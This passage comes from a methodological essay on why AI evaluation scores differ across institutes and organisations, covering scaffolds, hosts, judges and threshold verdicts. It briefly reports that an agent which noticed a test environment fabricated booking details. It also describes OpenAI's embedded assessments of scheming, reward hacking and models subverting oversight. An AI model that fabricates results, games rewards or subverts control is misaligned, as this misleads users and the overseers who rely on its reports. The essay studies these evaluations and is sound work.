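Baek and colleagues attribute the differences in general to the difficulty of reproducing results with independently built software. The institutes changed several parts of the test at once, so the scores cannot show which change lowered Model B's success rate.

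One clue is that all three models failed to reach the steps where they could have leaked something more often in Korea's runs than in Singapore's. For each model and both sets of scenarios, the share of safety criteria that did not apply was higher in Korea's runs. For Model C on the Korea-designed scenarios, the share was 19.1% in Korea's runs and 2.5% in Singapore's, although Singapore's exclusions may explain part of that difference.

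The way the simulated user replies is one plausible cause. In Singapore's system, the user replies each time the agent finishes its turn. In Korea's system, the agent has to call a tool to get a reply, so an agent that puts its question in an ordinary message might never get an answer. An institute could test this by replacing only this part of its software and rerunning the scenarios.

Even a working simulated user can mislead an agent. In one flight booking, Model D, playing the user, confirmed a reservation that did not exist and invented a confirmation number. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user started acting like an assistant and offered to help the agent. The agents generally recovered after a few turns, and Baek and colleagues saw no sign that this affected the scores.

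The tool servers may also matter, because agents sometimes react to signs that their surroundings are artificial. When one agent could not open a booking website, it concluded that it was in a "demo/test environment" and made up the reservation details. Such remarks were rare and appeared only in the flight-booking scenario, so they are unlikely to explain the gap on the Singapore-designed scenarios.

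Both institutes used the same judge, but it may not have been equally accurate on both sets of records. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's. For Model B on the Singapore-designed scenarios, they disagreed with the judge on two of 61 criteria in Korea's runs and on none in Singapore's. If most of the judge's mistakes counted against Model B, they could account for part of the 5.6-point difference in correctness criteria.

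Many of the disagreements were about interpretation. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the issue titles. The judge rated this safe because the agent had never opened the sensitive text. The human reviewer thought the criterion did not apply, since the agent had not shown whether it would remove the data.

### What two institutes can show about τ

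For Model B on the Singapore-designed scenarios, the two institutes' rates of fully correct runs have a standard deviation of 16.5 points. Subtracting the run-to-run noise leaves a τ of about 15 points. This estimate is extremely imprecise because it compares only two teams. Its 95% interval runs from about 4 points to more than 100, and the upper end is impossible for percentages. The data suggest that the institutes' systems affect this score differently, but they cannot show how widely a larger group of institutes would disagree.

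Combining all six comparisons of fully correct runs gives a τ of about 6 points, or about 4 if Singapore's excluded runs count as failures. Both figures depend on Model B's score on the Singapore-designed scenarios. Without it, the estimate would be zero, because the other five gaps are no larger than run-to-run noise would produce. All six comparisons come from the same pair of institutes, so they do not make up for the lack of a third institute.

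Two scores also cannot show which institute is unusual. Korea's system may have made the tasks harder for Model B, or Singapore's may have made them easier. A third independent system would help, but if its score fell between the other two, it would still be unclear which institute is unusual.

This τ reflects only the choices the institutes made separately, and they shared the scenarios, the criteria and the judge. Results will probably differ more when institutes choose these themselves, as psychologists' results did when each team wrote its own materials.

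### The International Network's joint exercises

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Before the Singapore–Korea study, the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), published a pilot comparing scores from the US, UK and Singapore institutes for one model, Llama 3.1 405B.

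| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers, and found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Correcting these differences reduced the standard deviation of the three scores from 3.4 points to 0.9.

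On the reading test, the institutes deliberately chose different prompts to see how much prompts mattered. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two used basic instructions. The standard deviation of their scores was 4.7 points, far more than the uncertainty of 0.4 points or less that the UK and US reported. The institutes could correct the mathematics scores because they had found a software fault, but there was no such fault to correct in the reading scores, since the right amount of effort to put into a prompt depends on the purpose of the test.

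A second exercise examined whether results change with the language of the test, and the Network described it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The third and largest exercise had nine participants and two parts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes who did what.

In the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests in all nine languages. Other institutes translated the tasks and marked the results in their own languages. France and Korea also ran variations, but with different models or settings. Differences between languages therefore cannot measure how much two institutes would disagree on the same test, and they may partly reflect who translated the tasks and marked the results.

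Disagreement between LLM judges and human markers shows why a shared scoring method matters. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two LLM judges disagreed with human markers on an average of about 23% and 28% of tasks. In the later Singapore–Korea study, which used narrow factual criteria, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on at least one criterion in about 8% of the Singapore runs the reviewers checked. The tasks and judges also differed between the studies, so the criteria may not explain all of the improvement.

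In the second part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on two sets of hacking challenges totalling 119 tasks. They began with the same settings, including a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. The shared starting point could have allowed a direct comparison of the three institutes, but Seah and colleagues report the main results by model and setting, not by institute, so readers cannot calculate τ from them.

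Most of the changes to settings had little effect. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate, but using new prompts or removing a tool made no significant difference in the main statistical analysis. In that analysis, temperature affected Model E and not Model F, but the list of key findings reverses the two models.

The hacking challenges also contained a fault that comparing the institutes' results would not reveal, because the institutes used the same tasks. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt", but its actual name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts.

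## When several organisations report the same benchmark for the same AI model

The Singapore and Korean institutes planned their comparison and shared most of their materials. Most organisations that test the same AI model do not coordinate, so their published scores amount to an unplanned many-teams study. Nobody recruited these teams, recorded their choices or kept them from seeing one another's results. Few published scores have a comparable second score, and about half of the comparisons that are possible show a gap of more than 5% of the scale. The largest gaps tend to come from differences in the scaffold, the company hosting the model, and the LLM judge.

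### Two rates of disagreement

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined 101,955 public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They matched the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, and counted how many parties had reported a result for each of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result.

That leaves about 900 pairs. Reuel and colleagues flag a divergence when the highest and lowest scores are more than 5% of the scale apart, which is five points for a percentage score. They give two rates:

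| What they count | Number | Number that diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with several parties | about 900 | about 65 (7.2%) |
| Groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric | 181 | 94 (51.9%) |

These rates measure different things, although the paper calls them equivalent. A pair counts as divergent if its scores differ on any metric. If the organisations used different metrics, the pair has no comparable scores, but it is still counted among the 900 as not divergent. The 181 groups contain only comparable scores. Each group belongs to one pair, so the groups cover at most 181 pairs, and at least 719 pairs had no comparable scores. More than a third of the pairs with comparable scores diverged.

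Two or more organisations reported scores for 166 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but Reuel and colleagues flagged only six of these models as having divergent scores. Many of the 166 cannot have had comparable scores. If they all did, only 15 of the 181 groups would be left for every other benchmark, too few for the other 88 divergences. One reason is that organisations name their metrics differently. HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University, labels its MMLU-Pro metric "COT correct", so the database does not compare it with another organisation's "accuracy".

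The definition of a party is also unclear. The paper's formula treats all independent testers as one party and the developer as another, but its examples treat each organisation separately. The counts fit the examples better, because only 180 pairs had scores from both a developer and an independent tester.

### Why "half" is a rough figure

The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. The 2025 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. If two organisations each run the test once and their results differ by two questions, the gap exceeds the threshold. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists AIME scores of 92.92%, 90.36% and 89.48% from three organisations for the same version of Qwen3.5-122B, a range of about one question. The gap is much larger for GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations. It scored 58.29 in a report by NVIDIA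 and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard.

Some divergences may come from errors in matching names. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of their software's matches and found that 98.3% were correct for models, 86.7% for metrics and 77.4% for benchmarks. The software can create a false disagreement by merging two different benchmarks, or hide a real one by treating one benchmark as two. In their most striking MMLU-Pro example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

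Repeated tests are also not a random sample of all tests. Organisations probably repeat popular benchmarks more often, and they may be more likely to retest a model when its published score looks wrong, which would make disagreement seem more common than it is. Copying makes disagreement seem less common, because a copied score matches the original without being a second test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. In 22 of them, the developers took some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, and they reran those models under one set-up in only eight.

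### Missing settings

Readers often cannot find out why two scores differ because reports omit the settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database that supplied the results for *Evaluation Cards*. The database covers 31 reporting formats. In the average format, 23% of entries give the temperature, 23% give the maximum length of an answer and 27% name the service that ran the model. Across all results, only 2% name the service, so the largest sources must be among those that omit it.

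Reuel and colleagues report that 96.5% of results lack at least one setting that another tester would need to rerun the evaluation. For the 180 pairs with scores from both developers and independent testers, the independent testers' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Part of that gap may come from how contributors collected the data, because a score copied from a table enters the database without any settings that the developer gave elsewhere.

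Without such details, even a large gap between scores can be hard to explain. Meta's LLaMA 65B had published MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% because different software ran the tests.

### Rerunning official tests question by question

Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce official HELM results for three older models on 14 benchmarks. They compared the official and new scores question by question, and found several kinds of mismatch:

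- On a test of matching product listings, both versions had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers but not one question in common. A different version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows before HELM drew its sample.
- On a reasoning test, the official record for Pythia-6.9B contained only empty answers, all scored zero. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which was also the signal to stop. The official run had apparently gone through a hosting company, while the new one used different software and produced real answers.
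- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores matched for each model. HELM's instructions set the temperature to 1.0, so answers vary by chance.
- Some other answers, mostly from Pythia-6.9B, differed for reasons that the researchers could not pin down.

A comparison of average scores could easily miss the first fault, since two samples of 1,000 similar questions may well give similar averages. Agreement on individual questions can mislead too. If a model has the same probability p of answering each question correctly, two independent runs give matching scores on a share of questions equal to

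p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.04, this is 92%, because the model is wrong nearly every time in both runs. Another complication with the factual test was that the official record had one answer per question, while the new run had five.

### Developers' scores on a simple test

Evaluators have fewer choices to make when running a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond than when testing an agent. Epoch AI found that scores ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and temperatures, but with only 198 questions in the test, this range was not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same. Prompt wording therefore seems to matter little for a modern reasoning model on this test, although the noise could hide a small effect.

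Epoch AI also compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own results. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below its own (Mistral Large) to 2.8 points above (Llama 4 Maverick), and the average absolute gap was 1.4 points. None of the gaps was statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but that could easily be chance.

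This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the check could not have detected small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about four to six points for the difference to be noticeable. Most of that uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test, and both sides used the same questions. If Epoch AI ran GPT-5 its usual 16 times, run-to-run noise would add at most about 0.6 points to the standard error. Comparing the results question by question would therefore be much more sensitive.

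The check also covered only one model per developer, the best that Epoch AI had tested. There was a clear gap for an earlier model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported a score of 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed but could not identify how, because evaluators often do not report their prompt and temperature.

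### Scaffolds and hosting companies

The choice of scaffold can change an AI agent's score by far more than noise does. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the standard error of the difference between two runs is at most about three points. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, though a typical change would matter less. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a related test, SWE-bench Pro, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

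Organisations may also run different parts of a benchmark under the same name. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI ran 477 for two of its models because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 tasks but would have failed the other 23 would score 67% on the full set. OpenAI has since stopped reporting this benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that scores increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

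Many testers run a model through a hosting company, whose mistakes can affect the score. When Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else the same, every model's score varied. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, rejected requests or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. The setting for how long GPT-OSS 120B should reason never reached one host, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. These problems were more common with newer models, which testers most want to evaluate quickly.

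Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, but it normally removes such errors before publishing a score. The results therefore exaggerate how much the choice of host would change a careful tester's scores. Even so, the way a tester connects to a model can change its score a great deal. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own programming interface and a standard one.

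Epoch AI calls both the scaffold and the host the biggest influence on scores. These claims are easier to reconcile if the first is about agents and the second is about models that many companies host. Careful testers can find and fix a host's errors, but they can have good reasons to keep using different scaffolds. A standard scaffold is better for comparing models, while a leading product such as Claude Code is better for finding out how much a model can do.

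### How much of the variation belongs to the scaffold?

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) divides the variation in agents' abilities into parts due to the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. It uses public runs of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. In the table, overlapping runs are those where each model appears with at least two scaffolds and each scaffold with at least two models.

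| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear with only one scaffold, so the data can hardly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. The second row is more reliable but imprecise, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share.

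A source of variation can have a small share of the variance and still have a large effect. The SWE-bench runs span three years of progress and range from 0.4% to 79.2% of tasks solved, so every other source of variation looks small by comparison. When several organisations test the same model, differences between models no longer contribute. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold and pairing parts together have a standard deviation of about 0.57 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task with an average scaffold, a set-up one standard deviation better would raise that to about 64%. The whole score would change less, because some tasks are too easy or too hard for the scaffold to matter. Scaffolds might also vary less among organisations that only want to measure a model than among the teams that submitted these runs to public leaderboards.

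Runs labelled with the same model and scaffold can still produce different results. Bulut predicted 24 SWE-bench runs from other runs with the same model and scaffold, and the predictions were off by 4.6 points on average. His 95% intervals contained the measured ability only 58% of the time. He attributes the extra variation to run-to-run noise and to differences that the labels don't record, such as the scaffold's version or the number of attempts.

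Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined whether rankings would survive a change of scaffold. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the relevant variation reflects lasting differences. Across nine benchmarks, it was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone. Adding tasks cannot fully close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be

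model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of scaffolds)

The interaction variance measures how much the differences between models' scores vary from one scaffold to another. If it equals the model variance, reliability cannot exceed 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.80 with four.

Bulut's results make the model look more dominant, but the two studies used mostly different benchmarks and different sets of models. Hardy and colleagues also had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so their estimates are imprecise. They found the most agreement between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks, but the records that Batzner and colleagues collected include a reversal on that benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 beat the newer Opus 4.5 by 51.1% to 42.2% with a scaffold called CORE-Agent, while Opus 4.5 won by 77.8% to 42.2% with Claude Code. The gap between the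 models with CORE-Agent could be noise, but Opus 4.5's 36-point rise from CORE-Agent to Claude Code is far too large to be noise.

### Judges on safety tests

On safety tests, the LLM judge can be the main source of disagreement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the variance of ratings by source on AILuminate, which tests whether a model's responses are safe in 12 categories of hazard. General differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. The total was 73% when their disagreements about particular responses and their reactions to different prompts were included. If two organisations use different judges, adding questions will average out many of the disagreements about particular responses, but it won't remove the effect of one judge being stricter than the other.

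*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that changing the scoring method affected the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the questions did, although the sample was small. Scoring methods with strict thresholds and explicit rules gave more stable results across sets of questions than methods that relied on a judge's own sense of what is unsafe. Scorers also agreed more on specific, answerable questions than on questions selected for toxicity.

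## How much disagreement to expect when several organisations evaluate one AI model

How much organisations disagree about an AI model depends mainly on how much of the test they share. If they run the same code on the same questions, their scores will usually differ by only a few points. If each uses its own scaffold, a gap of ten points is unsurprising. If they write their own tests, they can reach opposite conclusions even if none of them makes a mistake. Nobody has measured these differences across enough organisations to give firm numbers, so any estimate has to combine the studies of human teams, the few AI comparisons and some assumptions.

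### The cases side by side

The table shows the spread between teams divided by the standard error of one team's result. A value of 1 means the choice of team adds as much uncertainty as chance does. The last column gives the probability that two teams picked at random reach the same verdict. A dash marks a case without a comparable figure.

| Case | Same for every team | Left to each team | Teams | Spread ÷ standard error | Agreement on verdicts |
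|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | Data, question | Analysis | 29 | 1.1 | 56% |
| Brain scans | Scans, nine hypotheses | Analysis | 70 | – | 70% |
| Immigration | Survey data, hypothesis | Outcome, sample, model | 73 | – | 45% |
| Futures market, before feedback | Trade records, six questions | Measures, model | 164 | 0.6 to 2.0 | – |
| Work permits, free choice | Survey, question | Design, data cleaning, model | 146 | 3.9 | – |
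| Work permits, fixed design and cleaned data | Survey, question, design, cleaned data | Model | 146 | 1.1 | – |
| 100 published findings | Data, claim | Analysis | At least 5 per claim | – | About 67% |
| Multi-site replications | Protocol, analysis | Participants, staff | Often dozens per effect | 0.4 | – |
| Teams' own experiments | Hypothesis, pool of participants, analysis | Materials | 12 to 45 designs | 3.2 | Often significant in both directions |
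| AI agents, Singapore and Korea | Tasks, criteria, judge | Software around the agent | 2 | About 1 | – |
| AI reading test, three institutes | Questions | Prompt | 3 | About 12 | – |
| Public AI benchmark scores | Model, benchmark, metric | Everything else | 2 or more | – | – |

The ratios for multi-site replications and for teams' own experiments equal √(H² − 1), calculated from the median values of H that Holzmeister and colleagues report.

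Agreement on verdicts was low in every study that has a figure for it. Two teams answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would agree half the time, and the red-card teams agreed only slightly more often than that. The immigration teams had more ways to differ because they could also answer that the data did not allow a test.

Like I², the ratios depend on the standard error. In the work-permit study, the ratio fell from 3.9 to 1.1, but the spread of estimates narrowed by only about a quarter. Most of the fall came from the standard errors, which more than doubled when teams had to use a smaller sample. The ratio for the AI reading test was as high as 12 because the test had so many questions that the standard error was tiny. Evaluators can make the standard error of an AI model's score almost as small as they like, so for AI it is better to state the disagreement in points.

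### Three ways to evaluate the same model

Organisations that test one model may share the benchmark and the code, the benchmark alone, or only a broad question.

| What they share | What each chooses | Closest human study | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and code | Little beyond hardware and hosting | Multi-site replication | Standard deviation of 0.9 points between three institutes on a mathematics test, after they corrected their software |
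| Benchmark | Scaffold | Work permits with a fixed design | τ of about 6 points between Singapore and Korea, but possibly zero |
| A broad question | Tasks, scaffold and scoring | Teams' own experiments | No estimate of τ |

If the organisations share code, any remaining differences between their results should mostly be accidents, such as a host cutting answers short. Once the organisations fix these, they should disagree little.

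When organisations use separate scaffolds, some of their disagreement is legitimate. An organisation that wants to compare models and one that wants a model's best result are estimating different quantities, so neither should expect to get the other's number.

OpenAI commissions evaluations in which the outside testers share only a broad question. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended testing in which independent laboratories use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the topics included deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work in biology. Anthropic, which has exchanged alignment tests with OpenAI, says that designing scenarios for these tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team can explore them all, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose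 jailbreak and misuse risks*.

Results from organisations that each use their own scenarios may have no common scale. If one organisation finds deception in 4% of its scenarios and another finds it in 30%, the gap could come entirely from how much the scenarios tempted the model to deceive. The best available warning is the psychology project in which teams designed their own experiments to test the same hypothesis and sometimes got opposite results.

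### An estimate for three organisations

When several organisations use the same questions, each score differs from the average over all defensible set-ups for two reasons. One is the organisation's methods, with standard deviation τ, and the other is run-to-run noise, with standard deviation r. An unusually hard set of questions lowers everyone's score by roughly the same amount, so it cancels out when we subtract one score from another. The variance of the difference between two organisations is therefore

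2(τ² + r²)

If each organisation draws its own questions from the same large pool, the difficulty no longer cancels. The variance becomes

2(τ² + r² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation that comes from the choice of questions. For a test of 500 questions that the model answers correctly 70% of the time, r² + s² is 4.2 for a single run, so if r is 1 point, s is about 1.8.

Suppose τ is 3 points and r is 1 point. Each score then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²), or 3.16 points. The expected range of three values from a normal distribution is 1.69 standard deviations, which is 5.4 points here. If τ were zero, the expected range would be 1.7 points. These values of τ and r are assumed, not measured, and the table gives results for several others.

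| Illustrative inputs (points) | Expected gap, 2 organisations | Expected range, 3 organisations | Expected range, 10 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0, r = 1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| τ = 1, r = 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| τ = 3, r = 1 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| τ = 3, r = 1, different questions (s = 1.8) | 4.1 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| τ = 3, r = 0.25 (average of 16 runs) | 3.4 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| τ = 6, r = 1 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 18.7 |

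A τ of 1 is a reasonable guess for organisations that share code. The Singapore–Korea figure is 6, but it is uncertain. For a simple multiple-choice test, τ would probably be close to 1 even without shared code, since Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores were very close to the developers' own.

The actual range can be far from the expected one. With τ = 3 and r = 1, the highest and lowest of three organisations' scores would be within 1.7 points of each other about 8% of the time and more than 10.5 points apart about 5% of the time. Three similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that differences in method have little effect.

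More runs barely reduce the disagreement between organisations. Averaging 16 runs cuts an organisation's noise from 1 point to 0.25, but if all three organisations do this, their expected range falls only from 5.4 points to 5.1, and more runs cannot reduce it further. Adding questions has the same limitation, because it reduces s but not τ. An organisation can therefore publish a score with an error bar of half a point when the expected difference between its score and another competent organisation's is more than three points.

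Whether the error bar should include τ depends on the claim. Holzmeister and colleagues distinguish a conclusion about one particular design and analysis from a conclusion about the average of all the designs and analyses a researcher could defend, and they see no apparent reason to care more about the first. In AI there is sometimes a reason, because a company that will deploy a model in one scaffold needs to know how it performs there, and τ is irrelevant to that. But a claim about what the model can do in general covers other scaffolds too, so its error bar should include τ.

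The same framework helps organisations decide what to standardise, because the variances of independent sources add up. If scaffolds contributed a standard deviation of 2.5 points, judges 1.3 and prompts 1.0, τ would be

√(2.5² + 1.3² + 1.0²) ≈ 3.0

Agreeing on the scaffold alone would lower τ to 1.6, while agreeing on both the judge and the prompts would lower it only to 2.5. The sum is only approximate if the sources interact, for example when a judge misreads one scaffold's output.

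### What a pass mark does to the verdicts

Developers and governments often have to make a yes-or-no decision, for example whether a model is capable enough at hacking to require extra safeguards. Suppose safeguards are required at a score of 72% or more, and the model's average over all defensible set-ups is 70%. With τ = 3 and r = 1, each organisation has a 26% chance of scoring the model at 72% or more, so three organisations will disagree about the safeguards 58% of the time.

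| Distance from the average score to the pass mark | Three organisations split, τ = 3 | Three organisations split, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 75% | 75% |
| 2 points | 58% | 7% |
| 5 points | 16% | Almost never |

When the average is exactly on the pass mark, the organisations split three times out of four whatever τ is. τ determines how far the average can be from the mark before splits become rare. If τ is zero, a model two points below the mark will almost always score below it, and more runs will settle any doubt. If τ is 3 points, the organisations can still disagree about that model however many runs they do.

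The rule for combining verdicts then matters as much as the tests. In the same example, the safeguards would apply 60% of the time if one score above the mark is enough, 17% if two are needed and 2% if all three are. A developer that could choose its evaluator after seeing the results could avoid the safeguards 98% of the time, because at least one score would be below the mark. Whoever sets the pass mark should therefore fix the combining rule and the list of evaluators before anyone runs a test.

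### Where the comparison with human studies holds

An evaluator can rerun a model from the same starting point, whereas a psychologist cannot repeat an experiment on the same participants as if they had never seen it. Each organisation can therefore measure run-to-run noise directly by repeating its own test. Subtracting this noise can make τ too low when analysts share one dataset, but not when each organisation does its own runs.

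If two organisations disagree, one can also run its tasks in the other's scaffold, or send its transcripts to the other's judge, and see which swap makes their results agree. The organisers of the immigration project could only infer the influence of each choice from a statistical model.

Some AI tasks have checkable answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. By contrast, nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for pensions. Checkable answers make high scores more informative than low ones about what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network with one organisation's scaffold but not with another's, the model can do it, provided the success was genuine, so averaging the two results would be the wrong way to summarise them. Checkable answers help much less in measuring how often a model misbehaves, because that depends on the situations the evaluator chose.

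### Agreement through a shared error

The greatest weakness of the analogy is that AI evaluators use the same testing frameworks, benchmarks and sometimes judges, and an error that affects them all equally adds nothing to τ. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tasks and every organisation uses a judge that passes one in ten failed attempts. All of them will report about 64%. Adding more organisations will make this figure look more reliable but will not correct the error.

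The Singapore–Korea study by Baek and colleagues has this limitation because both institutes used Model D as both judge and simulated user. If Model D scored too leniently or gave unrealistic replies, comparing the institutes' scores would not reveal the problem. The study's human review is more useful for detecting such problems than the second institute's evaluation, because people are less likely to make the same mistakes as the judge.

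Agreement between teams can be strong evidence when their errors have separate sources. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, trace the multi-analyst approach to 1857, when four scholars independently translated an Assyrian inscription that none of them had seen before. Their translations matched almost perfectly, which was good evidence that scholars had deciphered the language correctly. The test would have been much weaker if all four had used the same dictionary.

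Another difference is that AI evaluators see only what each developer allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. An evaluator with access to the model might have reached a different conclusion because of different evidence rather than different judgement.

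AI evaluators also have different incentives from the immigration researchers, who were guaranteed co-authorship. An evaluator may depend on the developer for access to its next model, and a developer that tests its own model has an interest in the outcome. If these pressures push all the evaluators in the same direction, they will increase agreement. If they push only some of them, τ will include bias as well as honest differences in method.

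### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a programme that might seem well suited to measuring disagreement. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models.

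| Assessor | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in one large training run, including behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed? | Checkpoints and records from that run |
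| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | The internals of models |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The scopes of METR and Goodfire come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

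The topics overlap. METR and Apollo Research will both look for misbehaviour in training, and Transluce and Apollo Research will both examine what OpenAI's tests can detect. METR has also tentatively agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring, which is close to Apollo Research's question about whether subversion would be noticed.

The assessors are estimating different quantities. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. METR covers misaligned behaviour in general, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward). If METR found frequent reward hacking and Apollo Research found no subversion, both could be right, because a model can cheat on a task without trying to escape oversight. The two organisations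 may also be looking at different models. Opposite findings would need explaining, but nobody could calculate τ from them.

Unequal access would make any disagreement harder to interpret. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors' roles also differ. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

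Some disagreements might also stay hidden from the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, and will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models. OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce and Apollo Research, though both can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore see conflicts with another assessor's results that are not made public.

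METR and Transluce will both have transcripts of training and evaluation runs, so a small addition would allow a real comparison. OpenAI could give METR, Transluce and Apollo Research the same random sample of 1,000 transcripts and the same written definition of reward hacking, and ask each to estimate how often reward hacking occurs before seeing the others' answers. If one found it in 2% of transcripts and another in 6%, they could go through the transcripts they disagreed on together to learn whether they had read the definition differently or one of them had missed cases.

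### What the organisations would have to record

The 2021 guidance from Aczel and colleagues gives most of the rules for such a comparison. They recruited 50 methodologists, including organisers of earlier many-analysts studies, to revise and rate ten recommended practices. All ten had a median rating of at least 8 out of 9, although this may partly reflect the experts' own role in revising the draft. Adapted to AI, the practices most important for estimating τ are these:

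- The organisers give everyone the same question and ask for results on the same scale, without revealing what they expect. Each organisation names one main result, because several results from one team are not independent.
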